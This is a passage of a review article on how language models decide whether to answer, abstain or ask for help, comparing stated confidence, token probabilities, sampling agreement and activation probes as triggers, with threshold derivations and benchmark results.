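# Self-reports versus internal signals as the trigger for language model abstention and help-seeking

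## The choice between answering, abstaining and asking for help

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one short piece of text (a token) after another. They can write a fluent reply to almost any question, including questions they can't reliably answer correctly. A reply that is plausible, confident and false is usually called a hallucination.

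In November 2025, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and all three answered incorrectly (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Instead of answering, each model could have abstained, which means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It could also have sought help, by asking the user where the acronym came from or by passing the question to a person or a stronger system. Passing a question on is often called escalation, especially when the model is acting rather than talking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, faces this choice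 every time it calls a tool or commits a change without first asking somebody.

### What a trigger consists of

The trigger determines whether the model answers, abstains or asks for help. It consists of a signal that varies with how likely the model is to be right, a threshold on that signal, and either the model or an external gate to apply the threshold. The model applies it while writing its reply. An external gate is a rule in the surrounding software that compares the signal with the threshold, then releases the answer, blocks it or forwards it to someone else.

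Research on human and animal decisions has long distinguished between how confidence forms and the rule that turns it into action. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The distinction is useful because either part can fail separately. A good confidence signal doesn't help if the threshold for acting on it is badly set, or if nothing applies one.

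Researchers have tried four main kinds of signal:

- Stated confidence is the model's own report, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
- Token probabilities and sampling agreement come from the model's output. A model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the probabilities of the tokens in its answer give one measure of confidence. Sampling agreement takes several answers to the same question and counts how often they mean the same thing.
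- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a question has an answer, from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works.
- The model's own decision is the odd one out. The model simply answers or declines, and an observer has to infer from many such choices what signal and what threshold lay behind them.

The same internal signal can trigger abstention through an external gate or through the model's own report. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) notes that an external gate could use token probabilities, but its experiments instead retrain the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where those probabilities were low. The two designs differ in whether the gate or the model applies the threshold, and in whether anyone can change it afterwards.

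### Where the threshold belongs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, that is, when p(1 + L) ≥ L, or

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected points from answering at 70% confidence |
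|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses L = 9 points, a model that is 70% sure would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 95%, it would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

The top row describes how most benchmarks work. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

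To fix this, they state the penalty in the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, suggests the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, which is the rule above solved for L. When the group later tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9 all four scored below zero, so abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the same threshold and report that the models they tested responded even less to the penalty.

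Escalation needs a slightly different sum, because help costs something. Let a wrong action cost c_error, a request for help cost c_help, and a right action cost nothing. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_error. Asking is cheaper when c_help is less than that, which gives the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju: escalate when

p < 1 − c_help / c_error.

If an error is four times as bad as a request for help, the confidence threshold for acting alone is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 70% confidence, acting alone has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for asking. At 80%, the expected loss falls to 0.8, so the agent should act alone.

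The two rules are equivalent. Under the points scheme, abstaining forgoes 1 point compared with a right answer, and an error forgoes 1 + L, so c_help/c_error is 1/(1 + L) and the escalation formula gives a threshold of L/(1 + L). If c_error is four times c_help, L is 3. The escalation rule also assumes that the helper is right. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments this is true by construction, because the human's judgment is defined as the correct answer, but elsewhere the helper may be wrong. If the helper errs on a tenth of the cases, the expected loss from asking is c_help plus a tenth of c_error, and the 75% threshold drops to 65%.

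Both derivations also treat p as the true chance of being right, when all anyone has is an estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. A model that overrates itself by 10 points and applies a 75% threshold in fact acts whenever its true chance exceeds 65%. (Models left to choose for themselves also differ widely in the threshold they seem to apply, which is a separate problem.)

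### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks one class above another, here right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

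A signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and reports 50% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because any threshold either lets all 100 answers through or stops them all.

Now suppose the model reports 99% on the 50 right answers and 95% on the 50 wrong ones. These reports are badly calibrated, since none of the answers at 95% are right, but they rank every right answer above every wrong one. With the threshold at 0.9, where the rule for L = 9 would put it, the model gives all 100 answers and scores 50 − 450 = −400 points. With the threshold at 0.97, it gives only the 50 right answers and scores 50.

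A gate whose threshold can be refitted depends mainly on discrimination, meaning how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The operator tests different cut-offs on a sample of questions with known answers and picks the one that scores best. The number at that cut-off doesn't have to be meaningful as a probability. Moving the cut-off can't fix a bad ranking, and neither can a correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale. Kumaran and colleagues used one such correction, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They fitted the constant on 1,000 questions to reduce calibration error, and note that the correction leaves the ranking, and hence AUROC, unchanged.

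This argument has limits. A model that is only instructed to answer when its confidence is above 90% has to use its own confidence estimates uncorrected, so calibration matters a great deal. A refitted threshold depends on the quality of the sample used to fit it, and it may become less accurate when users start asking different things. AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, whereas a strict threshold depends mostly on the order near the top. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is useful but far from the tidy example above.

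### Answering less in order to be right more often

With a ranking like that, every threshold blocks some right answers along with the wrong ones. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and, if the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at all, raises accuracy on the questions the model still answers.

Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice, had the same model judge whether the two answers were consistent, and kept the first answer only if they were. Their published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro, without this check, got about 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, and abstained on 1%. With the check it got 61% right and 9% wrong, and abstained on 30%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 72% to 87%. Because the check resulted in ten fewer right answers and nineteen fewer wrong ones per hundred questions,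 it lowers the score on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but raises it if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

Plotting accuracy against the share of answers withheld shows the possible tradeoffs between the two. Wang and colleagues use the area under this accuracy-rejection curve to compare signals without committing to any penalty. If a signal carries no information, the curve is flat, because withholding answers at random doesn't change accuracy. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give guarantees from finite samples, to bound both the probability that the model answers and the probability that an answer it gives is correct.

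Hallucination rate and accuracy can each mislead when read alone. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model that always abstained would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Even the most accurate model listed therefore fails to give a fully correct answer to about a third of the questions, and how it responds to those questions still matters. Current models respond to such questions very differently. In September 2026, before the benchmark's latest revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

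### Three reasons to abstain

So far "the model may be wrong" has covered three situations. Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer a question that has an answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, give the example of a joke that somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. Someone with access to the page's history could find it. Sometimes the question leaves out information needed to answer it. One of their arithmetic problems asks for the total weight of chocolates two people make but gives only their relative speeds. Sometimes nobody can know the answer, as with their question about what people born deaf hear when they think.

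The right next step depends on why the model is uncertain. If it lacks knowledge, a search tool or an expert can supply it. If the question is incomplete, only the user can complete it. If nobody can answer the question, escalating it won't help.

Ren and colleagues tested whether models can tell such cases apart. They call the first situation model uncertainty and group the other two as data uncertainty. They gave 18 models a benchmark of over 3,500 questions, and the models had to answer each question or name the source of their uncertainty. They scored the labels with F1, which is high only when a model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% for data uncertainty and 29.0% for model uncertainty, and Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% and 4.0%. Models were much better at identifying problems with the question than their own limitations, and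 they often called the dragon question vague.

Extended reasoning often made this worse. On reasoning problems, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0.0% on recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning makes a model treat problems as solvable by default. These models are all older than the current leaders, so newer models may score differently. The distinction still applies, and it complicates every trigger, because a single low confidence value does not show which kind of help would be useful.

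### Signals in models that answer anyway

The main difficulty is often getting a model to act on a signal rather than finding one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a word that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions the answering word still scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a "control failure rather than a knowledge failure". That is a little strong, since an AUROC of 0.811 means that almost one in five pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question are ranked in the wrong order, and some errors would remain at any threshold.

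In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the model Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous clinical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written replies flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The difference between these figures means little because they measure different things, but a gate using a probe this accurate could catch far more than half the hazards with few false alarms. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a similar but visible failure, in which reasoning models may recognise that a question is missing information and still give a definite answer.

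An outside observer can therefore find signs in a model's activations that it doesn't know the answer, even when the model answers anyway. The model's threshold for answering may be set at the wrong level. Or the signal may have little effect on the choice, for instance because the choice depends on the confidence the model would report, and that report has lost much of the information in the activations.

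## Stated confidence as the trigger

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. Stated confidence can be a number from 0 to 100, a label such as "Highly likely" from a fixed list, or a hedge such as "I think" in the answer. An operator can use an external gate to compare the number or label with a threshold, or instruct the model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold.

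Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence before, while, or after it answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked each model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" in a single reply. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, showed each model its earlier answer in a separate call and then asked for a confidence rating. Some researchers ask before the model has attempted the question, so the number can apply only to the question, not to a particular answer.

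Stated confidence is popular because it needs only the model's text output. Many services hide token probabilities, and customers of a closed model can't read its activations. Token probabilities can be unavailable even for open models. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, queried five open models through a cloud service that returned empty probability fields on every call. Stating a confidence level also adds only a few tokens to the reply, and a person can read it without special tools.

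### Scores that bunch near the top

Models tend to report high confidence whatever their accuracy. When Kumaran asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for a confidence score on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, 292 of its 296 usable replies were "100", although it had answered only 60% of those questions correctly. A gate can't use such scores to decide when the model should abstain or seek help, because nearly all of them are the same.

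Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared three small models before and after such training. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B reported an average confidence between 45% and 52%, depending on the benchmark, while the instruction-tuned version reported 88%.

Bunching matters more because the small differences near the top only weakly rank right answers above wrong ones. Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on MMLU-Pro and on a four-option version of SimpleQA. Labels from a ten-step scale separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, and numeric ratings did so with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

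Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 and found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. The stated-confidence scores above are all lower than 0.71.

### Effects of the prompt and the wording

A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Kumaran collected a confidence label and a numerical confidence for the same answers, and the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. Ties lower such correlations, but the label and the number should agree more closely than this if they reflect the same underlying estimate.

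Miao and Ungar use the same weakness deliberately. They wrote ten notes to append to a request for confidence, each meant to produce answers in a different range. In one, they tell the model to assume it is probably wrong, to get 10–20%. In another, they tell it to trust its reasoning, to get 80–95%. The notes change the reported confidence even though the problems stay the same.

Kim and Kang studied what affects a model's stated confidence in a supplied answer. They gave answers to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without saying who wrote the answers. TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, lists several accepted spellings for each answer. The models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard spelling than in the first listed alternative, although both were correct.

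Across four benchmarks, models rated right answers only 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, meaning other models' mistakes on the same questions. The right answer got a lower rating in 22% of these pairs and the same rating in 46%, so picking the higher-rated answer, with a coin toss for ties, would find the right one about 55% of the time. The ratings were much better at identifying answers that could not be right, since answers borrowed from unrelated questions averaged only 18%. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own mistake 4 points above another model's.

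Comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities have an artefact of their own. The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text that comes before it, and researchers have read it after different texts. Kim and Kang held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only that text:

| Signal | Mean AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
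| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Which signal was better changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, counting only changes too large to be sampling error. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and it appeared even when the instruction asked for a short answer and didn't mention confidence. A claim that one signal beats the other is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt. For a gate, the relevant prompt is the one in use, and with that prompt token probabilities ranked the answers somewhat better.

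### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most users never ask for a confidence score and see only the wording of the answer. Sadi and colleagues measured how much that wording reveals by asking five open models 142 factual questions. The models were Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model got every question once in full and once with a key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

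The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The published rates imply that withholding every hedged answer would remove about 17% of the answers and lower the error rate from 44% overall to 40% among the rest.

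Removing the reference made the models somewhat more cautious, as it should have. They asked for clarification or declined on a third of those prompts. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, but they hedged these wrong answers about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

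Some features of the study probably lowered the hedging rate. The system prompt asked for concise answers, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The study also counted answers with words such as "likely" or "generally" as unhedged. A chatbot with a different system prompt might hedge more, but that would help only if the extra hedges were on wrong answers.

### Faithful uncertainty

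A hedge can accurately report the model's own state even when it is a poor sign of error. Yona and colleagues call wording faithful when the confidence it conveys matches the model's intrinsic confidence, which depends on how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. A model should therefore say "I'm not certain" when it might well contradict itself if asked again.

The definition and its metric come from earlier work by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. For an answer that makes one claim, the score is

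faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|,

where d is how decisive the wording sounds and c is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model writes flatly that somebody was born in 1950, but only 40% of its repeated answers are compatible with that. Then d is 1, c is 0.4, and faithfulness is 0.4.

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of c. Otherwise a model that usually repeats itself could score well by always sounding certain. With equal weights, always sounding certain earns exactly 0.5. Models have scored between about 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording follows the agreement between samples only weakly at best. (A model whose every answer sounded like an even bet would earn 0.75, so even a score of 0.7 doesn't prove that the wording varies with the model's confidence.)

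Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a more achievable goal than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model has to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6, but it doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true. They would rather have models hedge uncertain answers than withhold them, which preserves the correct answers that abstention would discard.

However, a model that makes the same mistake in every sample can state it without hedging and still be faithful. Perfectly faithful wording would therefore be only about as good a trigger as sampling agreement. Hedging also helps only when someone reads the hedge and can act on it. An agent that is 60% sure which file to delete still has to choose whether to delete it, leave it alone or ask.

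### Reasoning before reporting

Letting a model reason first can make its stated confidence much more useful. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B and controlled how long it reasoned before writing an answer and a confidence. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while average confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

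Better answers don't explain the whole gain. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, close to the 0.89 Podolak and Verma got by sampling ten answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.73, well short of the 0.86 from sampling.

Podolak and Verma's explanation is that reasoning works as a kind of sampling. The model writes down alternative answers as it reasons, and the confidence it states at the end summarises how strong those alternatives were. In support of this, a second model that read only the reasoning gave very similar confidences. They also conclude that the model has no hidden confidence signal that it could report without exploring alternatives first, but this doesn't follow, because a model may contain a signal and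 fail to report it, particularly when an experimenter cuts off the reasoning it was trained to do.

Reasoning also does not help in every case. In Kumaran's experiments, the AUROC of Qwen 3 235B's confidence labels on SimpleQA was 0.56 without reasoning and 0.54 with it, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

### How the report forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined models' internals to find where the reported confidence number comes from. They tested whether a model works out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it, or evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, and told it to give its rating without any reasoning.

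The tests depend on the order of the text. The prompt contains the question, the answer and a line break, then a request for a rating that ends in a colon. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request. If those activations control the rating, the model must have evaluated its answer before the request.

Several interventions point that way:

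- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break. This raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked at the final colon, but in later layers (30 to 35).
- **Patching.** They overwrote the answer with average values, and the rating fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the rating back, with the largest effect at layer 25.
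- **Swapping.** They moved activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same as before. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such directional effect.

Interventions at the token just after the line break had no effect, so the result doesn't come simply from disturbing the text near the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between tokens and found that, at the colon, the model uses the stored state instead of computing confidence afresh from the question and answer. The stored state also explained differences in the ratings that token probabilities did not.

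Patching the line break restored only part of the rating, so other routes probably contribute. Still, a confidence state that forms without any written reasoning is hard to reconcile with Podolak and Verma's strong conclusion. The experiments show when the state forms and that the report depends on it, but not how closely the state tracks whether the answer is right.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

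Miao and Ungar examined this link in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a question over 50 attempts, using the model's activations when prompted only for a solution. They trained another to predict the model's stated confidence, using its activations when prompted only for a confidence rating.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and its prediction rises as the activations move along that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly at right angles. Pushing the activations along the confidence direction would therefore leave the accuracy probe's prediction almost unchanged.

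Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the finding means that accuracy and reported confidence are no better aligned than chance would make them. This is still surprising, because the two quantities ought to be almost the same. Probes at right angles can also give correlated readings if the activations vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar checked for this by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power.

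The main weakness is that the two probes came from different prompts, and the confidence prompt asked for a rating before the model had produced any answer. When Miao and Ungar compared high and low cases within the confidence-only prompt, they found some alignment, with a cosine of up to +0.26. In a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". But that prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence that reasoning before the report helps.

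They then used the accuracy probe to correct the reports. For each problem, the probe predicts the model's chance of success, and a fitted curve gives the amount of steering that, on average, makes the model report that chance. On a mathematics benchmark, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

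This is good evidence that the activations of these small models contain a better estimate of success than their reports do. But the steered report is unnecessary as a trigger, because it restates what the probe has already measured. An operator who can run the probe could compare its output with a threshold directly.

### Correctness or readiness to commit

Stated confidence follows accuracy only loosely, and Kumaran proposes that it mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The test has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question, and a separate call asks for its confidence in that answer. Neither prompt mentions abstention. In the second, the model receives the question and its answer again and chooses whether to give the answer to a (fictitious) user or abstain.

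Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without extended reasoning and were tested on the four-option SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode reasoned before answering. They were tested on the same two benchmarks, as well as SuperGPQA-hard (hard specialist questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions that need free-form answers).

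Abstention varied enormously. Among the models without reasoning it ran from 6% to 83%, but every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For each confidence signal, Kumaran then calculated a decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

The first term measures how well the signal ranks answers that the model went on to give above answers that it withheld. These are the results on SimpleQA for the models without reasoning, using labels for stated confidence:

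| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, decision | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Gemma 4's labels separated the answers it would later give from those it would withhold quite well, but they hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the two was +0.26. For stated confidence, the gap averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, abstention prompt and report format. For token probabilities, it averaged close to zero over the 23 combinations where they were available. The pattern was the same with a more neutral abstention prompt that left out the standard prompt's warning to be careful.

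The gap comes as much from stated confidence being bad at predicting correctness as from its being good at predicting the decision. In GPT-4o and Qwen 3, token probabilities predicted the later decision better than the labels did. They also predicted correctness much better, which is why their gap is smaller. (Numbers from 0 to 100 predicted the decision better than labels in these two models.)

### Does the gap need a commitment signal?

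A gap can appear even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains exactly when its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how poorly it predicts which answers are right. If its AUROC for correctness is 0.65, the gap is +0.35.

Kumaran recognises this and compares two accounts. On the truth-only account, stated confidence is a noisy measure of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when it is low. On the truth-plus-commitment account, stated confidence also includes a component that affects whether the model abstains but is unrelated to correctness.

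To separate the accounts, Kumaran uses token probability as a stand-in for the evidence. A fitted line predicts stated confidence from token probability, and subtracting the prediction leaves a residual. Kumaran argues that if the truth-only account is right, this residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision. For labels, the residual predicted the later decision in all eight combinations of model and benchmark (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median 0.49). In the reverse subtraction, which removed what token probability shared with the labels, token probability still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

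This shows fairly convincingly that the report contains something that matters to the decision but is only weakly related to correctness. Calling it readiness to commit is a further step, because a model that often misjudges its own correctness could produce the same result if the same estimate feeds both the report and the decision. The errors in that estimate would remain in the residual and predict the decision but not correctness. For example, the model might overrate its knowledge of opera and underrate its knowledge of chemistry. The truth-only account predicts a residual unrelated to the decision only if the noise affects the report but not the decision. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly wrong and still count as confidence, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

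Kumaran's argument is weaker where it relies on the residual's AUROC for correctness, which fell below 0.5 in several combinations. Kumaran takes this reversal as strong evidence against the truth-only account, but bunched scores can produce a reversal on their own. If a model gives almost every answer the same confidence, subtracting a line that rises with token probability leaves residuals in the opposite order to token probability. The extreme case is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly all the confidence numbers were 100. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.79 for correctness there, and the residual had 0.215, almost exactly one minus that. The confidence labels are also bunched, though less than the numbers.

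The main result doesn't depend on the reversal. Kumaran also fitted regressions that predicted correctness from labels, numbers and token probabilities together. Typically, only about 2% of the explained variation was unique to the stated measures.

### The state just after the answer

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after the answer, where the patching experiments had found the stored confidence state. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with 0.66. The figures were only 0.68 and 0.53 at the end of the question, before the model had an answer to evaluate. Gemma 3 gave similar results after the answer (0.95 and 0.64), and in both models the two probe directions were almost at right angles.

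Gemma 4's answers formed two distinct clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. The model had therefore largely separated the answers it would give from those it would withhold before any prompt mentioned abstaining.

Some difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected, because the same model makes the later decision from nearly the same text, with no randomness in the sampling, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model. The 0.66 is more informative because token probability alone reached about the same figure on these questions, so the probe found no knowledge of correctness beyond what the output already expressed. Miao and Ungar found a richer accuracy signal in smaller models, but they were predicting how often a model would solve a question, not whether one particular answer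 is right.

To test for a causal effect on abstention, Kumaran took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability. Adding the remainder while the model made its decision raised abstention when the push was towards low confidence and lowered it by less when the push was towards high confidence, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained in the first place. The direction specific to token probability also affected abstention, as the four-phase abstention experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues would suggest.

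This test covers one model, because in Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate. It also doesn't show that the written report causes the decision. Kumaran claims that the report and the decision draw on a shared internal state. If so, withholding answers when stated confidence is low will tend to repeat the model's own choices and still release its confident mistakes. An operator can adjust the threshold, but gains little independent check on the model's judgment.

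### Reasoning models

The evidence is less complete for models that reason before answering. The gap was still positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. But the residual test requires a good separate measure of correctness, and token probability is no longer one after a model has reasoned its way to an answer, because nearly all the probability may then be on that answer, whether or not it is right.

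Kumaran could calculate token-based confidence for seven of these combinations, in most cases by reading the probabilities near or at the end of the reasoning. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven:

| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence | Token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
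| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA-hard | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SuperGPQA-hard | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The ranking of the two signals in models without reasoning doesn't hold for these models, and stated confidence was the better signal on the harder benchmarks. Because the stand-in for the evidence is so weak, the residual test can't show whether these models report a commitment signal or an ordinary, rather inaccurate estimate of being right. Even the best stated-confidence score is only 0.70.

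## Token probabilities and agreement between samples as the trigger

A gate can use the token probabilities of the answer or the agreement between repeated answers instead of the model's stated confidence.

### The probability of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so long answers look doubtful whatever they contain. A common remedy is the mean log-probability,

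(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36. The mean of their natural logarithms is −0.34, which converts back to a typical probability per token of 0.71. Averaging has a cost of its own. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five easy words dilute the one that matters.

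These probabilities are often too extreme. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Kumaran and colleagues also used. With a raw score zᵢ for each possible token i and a constant T, it gives

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

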